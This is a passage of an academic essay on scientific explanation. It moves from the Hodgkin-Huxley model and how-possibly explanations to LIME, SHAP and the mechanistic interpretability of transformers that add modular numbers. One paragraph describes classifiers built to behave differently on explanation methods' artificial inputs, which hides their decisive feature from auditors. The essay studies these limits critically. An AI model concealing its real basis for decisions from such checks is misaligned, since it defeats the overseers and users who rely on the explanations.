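Levy concedes that Hodgkin and Huxley never stated this picture explicitly, and their evidence for it was indirect. They had ruled out their carrier model and found that warming the axon made the sodium conductance rise much faster but hardly changed its maximum, as expected if heat speeds up the gates without adding new ones. Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, also defends the model as causal and in an important sense explanatory, and thinks its critics have misread the 1952 paper.

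Mauk's lookup table supports both sides. It shows, as Craver says, that n⁴ and m³h add nothing to the explanation of the impulse beyond the conductances they describe. But it also shows that the impulse depends on molecules only through those conductances. An explanation of the impulse can therefore leave out the molecules, though an explanation of the conductances cannot.

Levy and the philosopher William Bechtel have since defended abstraction more generally. They argue that leaving out details about the parts can reveal how the parts are organized. Levy suspects that philosophers of mechanism overlook this because they tend to think more often of machines, whose parts have definite places and shapes, than of populations.

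### From a puzzling catch to striped vegetation

The philosopher William Dray introduced how-possibly explanations in 1957, in reply to Carl Hempel. Hempel held that to explain an event is to show that it had to happen, given the laws of nature and the circumstances. Dray pointed out that people sometimes want to know only how something that seemed impossible could have happened. In his example, a radio listener hears that a baseball player has caught a ball twenty feet up a fence, and is baffled until someone mentions a ladder. The ladder explains how the player could have made the catch, but it does not show that he had to make it.

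Dray's explanation is also true, since the player did use the ladder. Dray uses "how-possibly" to describe the question, while Craver uses it to describe the evidence. For Craver, a how-possibly account is still a conjecture. A *how-plausibly* account fits what scientists already know about the parts, and falls between a how-possibly and a how-actually account. *How to Explain How-Possibly* adds that showing that something is possible doesn't explain how it is possible. A film of the catch, for example, would only show that the catch was possible. Many philosophers now think that highly idealized models, such as Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods, provide how-possibly explanations.

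Bokulich (2014), in *How the Tiger Bush Got Its Stripes*, argues that how actual an account is depends partly on how abstractly we state the thing to be explained, and not just on how much detail the account includes. Tiger bush is dryland vegetation that grows in regular bands with nearly bare ground between them. Lefever and Lejeune, in *On the Origin of Tiger Bush*, derived the bands from two effects. Plants help nearby plants reproduce, but compete for resources with plants further away. A band can therefore thicken, but the next one has to start some distance off. Meron (2019), in *Vegetation pattern formation*, attributes the variety of such patterns to the way growth depends on water moving sideways.

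Scientists can have good evidence that the bands form because plants help their near neighbours and compete with more distant ones, without knowing whether the water moves mainly over the surface, through the soil or through roots. The abstract account is then a how-actually explanation of why the plants form bands instead of an even cover, while each detailed account of how the water moves is still a how-possibly explanation.

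In 1952, Hodgkin and Huxley had strong evidence that changes in the squid axon's sodium and potassium conductance produce the impulse, but almost none about what changes the conductances. They made the same distinction themselves, claiming that the conductance changes were sufficient to explain the impulse but disavowing the particles in their account of how the conductances change. Craver's scale is still useful, but we need to apply it to each claim separately rather than to the model as a whole.

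### Which details an explanation needs

Craver wrote in 2006 that an ideally complete description of a mechanism would be unwieldy and would enlighten nobody. Critics later attributed to him and David Kaplan the view that every added detail improves an explanation, which may seem to follow if an omission can be a gap. Craver denies ever having held this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*.

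In *Are More Details Better?* (2020), Craver and Kaplan answered that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that to find out which are relevant we should state the phenomenon as a contrast. We need the dependence of sodium conductance on voltage to explain why an axon fires instead of staying at rest, and the subunits of the potassium channel to explain why potassium conductance rises after a delay instead of immediately. Details about the DNA in the cell's nucleus are irrelevant to both.

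A problem with this rule is that each part has its own parts. A subunit's movement depends on its chemical structure, which depends on its atoms, and all of these affect the impulse. Without a limit, a complete explanation would have to go down to fundamental physics. The contrast can supply a stopping point, because different molecules that produced the same conductances would produce the same impulse. An explanation of why the axon fires can therefore stop at the conductances. This is close to Strevens's test for difference-makers.

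Levy could accept the rule about relevance and still disagree with Craver and Kaplan about what abstraction is good for. They count its benefits as real but not explanatory, whereas Levy thinks that leaving out detail itself helps to explain. With a complete record of every channel in an axon during one impulse, anyone could add up the currents and recover the voltage. But the record alone would not show that the impulse would have been the same if different channels had opened, provided that equally many of each kind were open at each moment. Craver also values explanatory depth, and answering this "what if" question adds depth, so Levy's abstraction contributes to the explanation.

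### Evidence that a mechanism is the actual one

In the 1960s, Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong began to argue that ions pass through protein pores with gates. The idea met resistance. Hille recalled that at meetings of the Biophysical Society between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists asked anyone who used the word "channel" to state first that the word implied nothing about the mechanism.

Craver describes the kinds of evidence that changed their minds. One is detection by methods with different weaknesses, so that an error in one is unlikely to appear in the others. According to *Acoustic neuromodulation from a basic science prospective*, Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann confirmed that channels exist with single-channel recordings in 1976, and Roderick MacKinnon and colleagues crystallized a potassium channel in 1998. Biochemists also isolated and sequenced channel proteins.

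Researchers also need to show that the part contributes to the behaviour. They can do this by changing the part and observing the effect on the behaviour, and the reverse. The poison tetrodotoxin blocks sodium channels, and an axon treated with it cannot fire. When researchers inject current to make a cell fire, they can observe the channels opening. The part must also exist under the conditions in which the behaviour normally occurs, not only in a contrived experiment.

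The neurons and weights of a neural network are known to exist, but the features and steps in an explanation are groupings that a researcher has proposed. Such a grouping can fit the network's outputs as well as n⁴ fitted the potassium current without being part of the mechanism. Interventions are again the obvious test. Looking at the intermediate values also helps, and doing so ruled out the rival account of the two-neuron network.

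In the axon, a side effect with no known function in signalling played a similar role. Hodgkin and Huxley reasoned that if a charged component has to move within the membrane before sodium can pass, that movement is a small electric current. They could not detect this current, and estimated that it could hardly exceed a few per cent of the peak sodium current. Later researchers detected it, and any proposed mechanism for how a channel senses voltage now has to account for it.

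## Linear approximations of a classifier: idealization or deception

Hodgkin and Huxley fitted formulas to a membrane whose working parts they could not see. Many methods for explaining AI similarly treat a neural network as a *black box*, ignoring its inner parts and fitting a simple formula to its inputs and outputs. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether such a formula is an idealization, like those behind the ideal gas law, or a plausible explanation that misleads the people who rely on it.

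### How LIME explains a decision

Much of the argument has been about LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced. LIME explains individual decisions of a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories.

Suppose a bank's network rejects a loan application. LIME makes thousands of copies of the application, changing details such as income or debt, and runs the network on each one. It then finds the linear formula that best matches the network's outputs. A linear formula multiplies each number in the application by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit, with weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ has 37% of the full weight, and one at distance 2σ has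 2%. LIME reports the coefficients. If debt has the largest negative one, LIME presents debt as the main reason for the rejection.

To explain a decision about a text, LIME deletes words, and for a photograph it greys out patches. It also limits how many parts of the input the formula may use, often to ten, so that people can read the result. (Researchers in this area call any part of the input a feature, whether or not the network represents it internally.)

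Suppose that the black box simply multiplies two numbers, x and y, and we want to explain its output of 6 for the inputs 2 and 3. Four altered copies are enough:

| x | y | Black box, xy | Linear formula, 3x + 2y − 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 11 |

All four are equally far from the original, so they have equal weight. Raising x from 1 to 3 adds 4 to the output when y is 2 and 8 when y is 4. The average increase is 6, or 3 per unit of x, so the coefficient of x is 3. The same reasoning gives y a coefficient of 2, and the best linear formula is 3x + 2y − 6.

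For 2.1 and 3.1, the formula gives 6.5, close to the true 6.51. For 4 and 5, it gives 16 instead of 20. The error is always (x − 2)(y − 3), so it is zero if only one input changes. The formula leaves out how the effect of each input depends on the other. In the formula, raising x by 1 always adds 3, but the true increase is 10 when y is 10.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME could reveal a fault they had planted. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf and no husky had snow behind it. The classifier learned to detect snow. The researchers then showed 27 graduate students ten of its decisions, including two mistakes. At first, 10 of the students trusted the classifier. After they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only 3 did. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

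Ribeiro and colleagues also described two limits of LIME. No set of patches can explain a classifier that labels sepia photographs as "retro", because the tint covers the whole image. If the classifier's output curves sharply even near the original input, no linear formula will fit it well, although LIME can report how poor the fit is.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wrote that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If an explanation agreed with the black box on every input, we could use the explanation instead. So if we need the black box, any explanation of it must disagree with it on some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the black box on 90% of inputs is wrong on the other 10%, and users don't know which inputs those are.

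This argument works against an explanation that is meant to reproduce the whole network, but LIME has a narrower purpose. For the two-neuron network that computes the distance between a and b, LIME would find the formula a − b at a = 7 and b = 4, provided that a stays larger in all the altered copies. This formula is exactly right wherever a is larger, but it can't replace the network, which must also handle inputs where b is larger. An explanation can therefore be fully accurate within a limited scope.

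Rudin's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a formula can match a model's outputs while relying on different features. Suppose a model uses age and criminal history to predict whether people released from jail will be arrested again. Because both are correlated with race in the data, a formula based on race could reproduce many of the predictions, although the model never uses race. Rudin thinks journalists at ProPublica may have mistakenly concluded that COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use, depends on race when they fitted a linear model to its scores.

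LIME is partly protected against this mistake because it can change a person's race in the data without changing their criminal history. But changing features separately also creates people who could not exist, such as the 17-year-old with a doctorate in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026). The model's outputs for such people affect the explanation, even though they never affect a real decision.

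Rudin recommends models that are simple enough to understand directly. For example, three rules about age and past crimes predicted new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. If a method only approximates a black box, she would call its output a "summary of predictions" instead of an explanation.

### Fleisher's reply

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls the general worry the *rationalization objection*. Critics argue that LIME's formula probably provides little understanding of the network, because it performs a different computation and sometimes gives a different output. Fleisher accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows. The derivation of the ideal gas law also misdescribes how gases work, and the law's predictions are imperfect, yet students understand gases better after learning it.

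He argues that LIME's distortions have the same benefits as scientific idealizations. They simplify the classifier to a linear formula that a person could work out with pen and paper. They show what makes no difference, as when LIME greys out the irrelevant parts of a photograph. They also focus attention on one pattern among many. For example, a loan applicant may want to know about small changes in income, not enormous ones that will never happen.

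The comparison with gases is weakest on flagging, Fleisher's second benefit, which requires that an omitted feature be irrelevant. Physicists who set the interactions between molecules to zero can use the virial expansion to check that the missing terms are small. A feature missing from LIME's formula may make no difference, but it may also matter only when it changes by a large amount, or have ranked eleventh when the formula was limited to ten features. Fleisher's third benefit allows LIME to ignore features that matter, so someone who sees only the greyed-out photograph can't tell whether a missing feature is irrelevant.

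Fleisher claims that nothing about the approach makes success impossible, not that every LIME explanation succeeds. The three benefits are only fallible signs of a good idealization, and he would judge LIME's formulas as we judge scientific models, partly by how well they predict. He concedes that different methods often disagree and that successful uses may still be rare.

### Sullivan's framework

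Sullivan agrees that containing falsehoods does not in itself make an explanation bad, but asks for evidence that the falsehoods are harmless. Her example is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, it assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. As a result, the model attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed the assumption.

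Her framework evaluates a method in stages, starting with its *purpose*. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to help people decide whether to trust a model, but people can trust what they don't understand, as patients can with a doctor's diagnosis. If the purpose is better decisions, an explanation may succeed without describing the model correctly. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an experiment in which highlighting parts of chest X-rays made teams of radiologists and AI 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions. The paper also cites evidence that explanations with no content can increase trust about as much as real ones, so user trust is poor evidence that an explanation is true of the model.

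The next stage is the *idealization practice*, the general method of simplifying and its justification. Sullivan assumes, as Fleisher does, that LIME aims at minimalist idealization, which distorts only what makes no difference. The *ideals* of that practice are simplicity and isolating the difference-makers. *Rules* turn the ideals into tests, and she considers three:

- *Map*: the explanation and the black box give the same output for every input.
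- *Elimination*: removing any of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the black box's decision unchanged.
- *Prob*: one of the other rules holds with at least some chosen probability.

The formula that predicts arrests from race shows why the map condition is not enough. The formula could come close to satisfying that condition, but it would fail the elimination condition, because removing criminal history, which the formula ignores, would change the model's predictions.

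LIME does not satisfy map. Sullivan cites a 2019 comparison by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues in which the best method agreed with the black box about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. In *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets* (2020), LIME agreed with neural networks on 82% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) used LIME's explanations as rules for predicting a model's decisions on three credit datasets, and found false positive rates of 3%, 16% and 20%. But map is a harsh test for a formula that LIME offers only for one neighbourhood, just as 3x + 2y − 6 can still be used near (2, 3) despite its error of 4 at (4, 5).

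Elimination suits LIME better, since we can apply it to one decision at a time. In 2024 Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested it. Ribeiro and colleagues had come close by training classifiers that used at most ten words in any review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found over 90% of those words, but the classifiers were simple enough to understand without it. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) proposes scores for whether LIME's top features are necessary and sufficient for an output. These scores test the features LIME includes, whereas elimination tests those it leaves out.

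Sullivan's last stage is the *user-facing explanation*. Even a successful idealization can mislead users who don't know its limits. Physicists know roughly where the ideal gas law fails, but a loan applicant who receives a bar chart of coefficients may not know that it is an approximation.

She finds similar failures in *counterfactual explanations*, which describe a small change that would have reversed a decision, such as paying off a debt. These explanations serve several purposes that can conflict. If a bank's model rejected someone mainly because of their race, advice about debt might help them get a loan, but it would hide the main reason for the rejection. The advice must also work in practice, and paying off a debt may use up savings that are also an input to the model.

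### Manipulated models and missing guarantees

A dishonest developer can exploit the impossible people that LIME generates. Sullivan cites a 2020 paper in which Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that relied on one feature for real cases but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that explanation methods create. This hid the most important feature from both LIME and SHAP, a related method that divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. This is a clear failure of elimination, because the explanation leaves out the feature that decides real cases.

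Sullivan suggests using several methods together, partly because attacks designed for LIME did not work on SHAP, although attacks on SHAP did affect LIME. But someone must then decide what to do when the methods disagree. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), LIME and SHAP agreed on eight of the ten most important features of a credit-risk model, but SHAP ranked LIME's top feature eleventh.

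Even an honest explanation may contain little information. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the black box could be computing. They prove that the exact slope of a function at one point is not informative if all we know is that the function is smooth and its outputs are bounded. Bending any such function in a tiny region around the point can give it any slope there without changing its outputs elsewhere. The slope becomes informative if we also know that the function's slopes and curvature are low.

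With this extra knowledge, we could work out where 3x + 2y − 6 is safe to use, as we can for the ideal gas law by using the van der Waals equation. For example, if we knew that the slope of the black box changed by at most 1 per unit of distance, we could work out that the formula's error is at most half the squared distance from (2, 3). This bound is 0.01 at (2.1, 3.1) and 4 at (4, 5), which equals the actual error at each point.

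Günther and colleagues treat LIME as an approximate slope. But LIME samples a whole neighbourhood, so reporting how well its formula fits there provides some of the missing information, though it doesn't bound the error at unsampled inputs.

### Why a faithful account may say little about the world

Suppose all these problems were solved and we had a faithful explanation of a highly accurate model. Scientists often want to use such an explanation to learn about the phenomenon the model predicts. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that accuracy and faithfulness cannot justify this inference, however high they are. Accuracy measures how well the model's outputs match outcomes in the world, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the model. Neither measures whether the model reaches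 its outputs in the way the world produces the outcomes.

Their first case is networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Explanations showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of an image. Researchers confirmed this by swapping markers between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers predicted the disease only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The explanations were faithful, but researchers needed to know about radiology and where the images came from to recognize that the markers had nothing to do with the disease.

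In that case, testing at other hospitals exposed the problem. Oh and Jin next imagine that patients' positioning accompanies the disease in every group that anyone can test. A model that detects positioning and a model that detects disease would then make the same predictions on all the available data. To tell the models apart, researchers would have to create an exception, for example by adding signs of disease to an image without changing the patient's position, which requires knowing what the disease looks like.

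Finally, they imagine a model that is right about every possible input. Even that model could reach its answers by steps unlike those in nature. A faithful account of its steps could suggest how the disease might work (a how-possibly explanation), but only independent evidence could show that the disease actually works that way (a how-actually explanation).

This is a strong argument against learning about diseases from explanations of models alone, but not against using LIME to explain the model. The students learned nothing about wolves when they found out that the classifier detected snow, but they did learn something true about the classifier.

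### Whether it helps to look inside

Fleisher is right that an explanation can be false in places, and work quite differently from the network, and still help someone understand a decision, as in the wolf experiment. But his three benefits don't show that a particular LIME explanation has succeeded, because a misleading formula can be just as simple and leave out just as many features. To show that, we need something like Sullivan's elimination test, together with a stated neighbourhood in which the formula holds. A LIME explanation that passes approximates how the output depends on the input near one case, but it doesn't describe the network's steps between input and output.

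LIME could not distinguish the two-neuron network from its rival, which subtracts the smaller number from the larger, because the two networks always give the same outputs. More queries would not help, but examining the neurons would show which network it is. An account of a network's inner parts can therefore explain how the network works better than a fit to its inputs and outputs can, though such a fit may be enough to find out whether snow affects a classification.

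Sullivan's tests still apply to explanations of a network's inner parts. These explanations also leave out most of the network, and researchers who simplify transformers have found that a simplified version can match the original on familiar inputs but fail on new ones. Interventions on the inner parts can be as artificial as LIME's 17-year-old with a doctorate, since setting a neuron to zero may put the network into a state that no real input produces. More detail about the network also does not answer Oh and Jin's objection. They accept that a circuit is more informative than a list of important features, but the information is still about the network.

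## A network trained on modular addition: how much its algorithm explains

In modular addition, counting starts again from zero at a fixed number called the modulus. On a clock, for example, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out how it does so. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) called the network's method "a completely understandable algorithm". Modular addition soon became a standard test case for mechanistic interpretability.

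Nanda and colleagues' account covers the steps between input and output, which a LIME formula does not. Other researchers have since examined those steps in hundreds of similar networks, and their results show which of the original simplifications mattered.

### Adding angles on a circle

The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112. It has one layer of four attention heads, followed by an MLP of 512 neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through them it began to add the other pairs correctly. Researchers call this late improvement *grokking*. Memorised sums cannot explain correct answers to new pairs, so the network must contain a general method.

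The method treats numbers as angles. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2 o'clock.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine. These are 0 and −1 for 270°, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 150°. Two trigonometric identities give the cosine and sine of the total:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

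sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60°. Each candidate answer c then receives the score cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, here 30°. The score is 1 for c = 2, 0.87 for c = 1 and c = 3, and −1 for c = 8, which is on the opposite side of the clock. The network's answer is the candidate with the highest score.

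### Why one circle is not enough

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are 3.2° apart. The right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.9985, so a tiny error anywhere in the calculation could give a wrong answer the highest score.

The network therefore uses several circles, each with its own *frequency*. At frequency k, adding 1 to a number moves it k places round the circle instead of one. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 is 112 places away, one short of a full turn, so it scores 0.998. Some wrong answer scores this high at every frequency, because 113 is prime and the numbers always fill all 113 places. But different answers do so at different frequencies. At frequency 35, the answer that is wrong by 8 scores −0.99.

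The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. If all five had equal weight, the totals would be:

| Candidate | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Wrong by 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| Wrong by 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
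| Wrong by 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

No wrong answer has a higher total than 2.6, so the right answer now leads by 2.4 instead of 0.0015.

### The evidence for the algorithm

The network produces about 1.4 million scores across all possible pairs. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of their variance, meaning that its squared errors add up to 5% of the total of the scores' squared deviations from their average. Nanda and colleagues also looked for the intermediate steps and found ten directions in the neurons' activations, two for each frequency, that closely follow the cosine and sine of the summed angle. The cosine and sine explain 93% to 98% of the variance along these directions.

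Interventions support the same account. The researchers measured the network's *loss*, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the right answer. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while deleting everything except the five frequencies lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the activations raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from random guessing.

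The 70% improvement is good evidence that the five frequencies are enough to produce the right answers. But it also shows that the simplified network differs from the real one, since the deleted parts made the real one slightly less confident. An explanation of why the network adds correctly can leave these parts out, but they are needed to explain its exact confidence in a particular sum. Nanda and colleagues similarly ignored a connection that bypasses the neurons, because removing it did not change accuracy and left the loss tiny, though three or four times larger.

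Four more networks, trained from different random weights, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each. The algorithm is therefore common to all five networks, though each has its own set of frequencies.

### What the first account idealized and what it only named

The exact cosines are an idealization. Along one of the ten directions, for instance, the network computes roughly 44.6 cos A cos B − 43.6 sin A sin B, which the explanation simplifies to 44.1 cos(A + B). The measured variance shows that the simplification loses little. The network's accuracy alone would not show this, because networks without exact cosines can also be accurate. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealized networks reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons grows, even when square waves, which jump between two values, replace some or all of the cosines.

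The formula also treats all pairs with the same sum alike. On the twelve-hour clock, it gives each candidate answer the same score for 9 + 5 as for 7 + 7.

A larger gap was that Nanda and colleagues did not show how the MLP's neurons multiply. The trigonometric identities require the network to multiply numbers that depend on the two inputs, but the neurons only add numbers and set negative totals to zero. The researchers found that two of the attention heads approximately multiply, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52, while the other two heads only amplify the signal. The products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must therefore come from the neurons, and the researchers did find them in the neurons' activations.

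This part of the account, like Hodgkin and Huxley's n⁴, described a change without identifying what produced it. In Craver's terms, the account was a mechanism sketch, though a much more complete one than most.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of small transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. The other had fixed attention, which always gives the two inputs equal weight and so cannot multiply them. The researchers concluded that the transformers with ordinary attention add angles, as Nanda and colleagues had described. They named this method the *clock* and the other transformers' method the *pizza*.

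A pizza network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 and 0 + 2 both equal 2. The midpoint between 9 and 5 lies halfway from the centre to 7, and the midpoint between 0 and 2 lies close to 1, on the opposite side. The midpoints of all pairs that sum to 2 lie on the line through 1 and 7. Each other answer has its own line, and together the lines divide the circle into slices.

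To identify the line, the network must ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. It can do this by taking an absolute value, which neurons can compute easily, as the two-neuron network for distance shows.

The pizza method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre, where all the lines cross, and so is that of 9 and 3, although the sums differ. The pizza formula multiplies every score by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is 0.5 for 9 and 5 but 0 for 10 and 4. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the multiplier is still below 0.03 for some pairs. Extra circles help because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

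When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in this network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. In new networks with gradually stronger attention, the method switched from pizza to clock. By their strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers did not analyse in detail.

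These findings reduced the scope of Nanda and colleagues' explanation, because they showed that a small transformer can do this task with perfect accuracy without using the clock. The findings did not show that the explanation was wrong about the original network, which had ordinary attention.

### How the neurons double an angle

In a pizza network, the neurons have to double an angle. The midpoint between 9 and 5 is at 210°, and doubling this gives 420°, or 60°, the position of the answer. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how the neurons do this.

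Each neuron has a preferred angle φ. It responds most strongly when the midpoint is at φ, and not at all when the midpoint is more than 90° away. Its output raises the scores of candidates near the angle 2φ. One neuron gives only a crude estimate of the answer, but the preferred angles are spread roughly evenly round the circle, and the errors largely cancel. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral over a full turn:

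∫ max(0, cos(s − φ)) cos(θ − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − θ)

Here s is the angle of the midpoint and θ is the angle of the candidate. The result is largest when θ equals 2s, so the chosen answer is the candidate at twice the midpoint's angle. In the real network, each neuron supplies one rectangle of the area under the curve.

Treating the network as having infinitely many neurons is an idealization, like treating a gas as having infinitely many molecules, but here one can calculate the error. It was between 3% and 5% for the network's four frequencies. Yip and colleagues also proved upper limits on the error without running the network on every pair. These limits, between 48% and 70%, are much higher than the calculated errors because the proof allows the curve to be as steep as possible everywhere.

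They then checked 151 networks. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, as the account requires. The error was below 10% for 82% of the circles in those 100 networks. This filled the gap in the mechanism for most pizza networks, but it did not automatically do so for the original network, where attention varies with the input.

Yip and colleagues also found that the pizza formula explained 86% of the variance in their network's complete scores, while the clock formula explained 98%. The network had fixed attention, so it should have been a pizza. The clock formula fit better because most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, which adds a term with the multiplier −cos(w(a − b)). This multiplier is largest for opposite numbers, where the pizza multiplier falls to zero. If the extra term had half the weight of the main one, the combined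 multiplier would stay between 0.5 and 0.75 for every pair, so the scores would depend much less on a − b, as in a clock.

Zhong and colleagues had noticed these extra circles but thought they contributed little to the predictions, because the extra circles alone got only 16.7% of sums right. Keeping one circle at a time had also removed the extra circle's contribution, which helps explain why the pizza formula fitted so well. In this case a later analysis corrected the error, by showing that a component that was almost useless by itself changed which formula best described the whole network.

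### Which part of a neuron's rule matters

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) had already derived exact weights for a simpler network that adds in a similar way. Yip and colleagues object that the paper didn't show that trained networks follow the formula in full, so by their standard it offered only a how-possibly explanation.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, tested trained networks more directly. Their networks had no attention and added modulo 23. After training, the researchers replaced the rule that each neuron applies to its total:

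| Rule applied to the total x | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Zero if negative (the original) | 100% |
| Absolute value of x | 100% |
| x² | 100% |
| x unchanged | 4.1% |
| x³ | 3.6% |

Guessing would give 4.3% accuracy. The rules that work treat positive and negative totals at least partly alike. The original rule equals half of x plus half of its absolute value, and the contributions from x cancel across the neurons. The absolute value is therefore the difference-maker, and if the question is why the network answers correctly, replacing the original rule with x² is an idealization that meets Strevens's test.

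Using x² and perfectly balanced neurons, He and colleagues calculated what the scores should be. For 9 + 5 modulo 23, the right answer, 14, would score 10.5 on a suitable scale. Two wrong answers, 18 (9 + 9) and 10 (5 + 5), would score 4.75, and all the others −1. The clock formula cannot predict this difference between wrong answers, because it depends only on the sum. Dropping the assumption that all pairs with the same sum are alike lets us predict which wrong answers score highest.

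### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) looked for a single description that covers the clock, the pizza and networks without attention. The one they proposed, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, is based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that a number's remainders when divided by 7 and by 13 determine its remainder when divided by 91. If the first two are 3 and 10, the third must be 10.

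Because 113 is prime, the problem doesn't split up exactly in this way, but each circle still narrows down the answer. At frequency 14, numbers that are 8 apart are neighbours, so a high score picks out a group such as 2, 10 and 18. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an *approximate coset*. Other frequencies pick out other groups, and only the right answer belongs to all of them. They proved that the number of randomly chosen frequencies needed to give the right answer a comfortable lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They also replaced neurons with ideal waves in networks of many sizes and depths, usually without loss of accuracy.

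This account describes the networks at a different level, leaving out whether a network multiplies or takes absolute values. The omission need not make the account false. It applies to more networks than the clock or the pizza does, but it explains less about each one.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further, arguing that the clock and the pizza are not different algorithms. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs and compared each neuron's total input before the cut-off at zero. With either kind of attention, the totals for one frequency usually lay on a flat disc, as the pizza method predicts. The same was true of a supposed clock network they downloaded from Zhong and colleagues. They concluded that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

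If so, Zhong and colleagues were wrong to think they had found two algorithms, and the first account of ordinary attention also needs correcting. The evidence about the neurons' inputs is strong, but two findings complicate the conclusion. Zhong and colleagues measured real differences between the two kinds of network, including how much the score of the right answer depends on a − b. Nanda and colleagues found two heads in the original network that multiply, which a network using only the pizza algorithm would not need.

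Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They stress that this depends on the chosen level of abstraction. By this test, the clock and pizza formulas are not equivalent, since they give different scores for opposite numbers. At the level of approximate cosets, however, both kinds of network implement the same algorithm. Someone who wants to know which sums are hardest for a network needs the more detailed level.

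### Why the network has these frequencies

The algorithm explains how the network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, but not why training produced those five. He and colleagues offer an answer for their simplified networks. At the start of training, every neuron contains a random mixture of frequencies, which all grow at once. The one that starts out strongest, with its input and output waves most nearly aligned, grows fastest and eventually dominates the neuron. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, instead use the statistics of the training data to derive why the frequencies develop almost independently of one another.

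The number of frequencies is less well understood. Networks with a single layer of neurons and no learned representation of the inputs use every available frequency, which would be 56 for modulus 113. McCracken and colleagues found that adding another layer, or letting the network learn how to represent its inputs, reduces this to a handful, but they do not know why.

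## Explanatory depth against accuracy: falling bodies and very small networks

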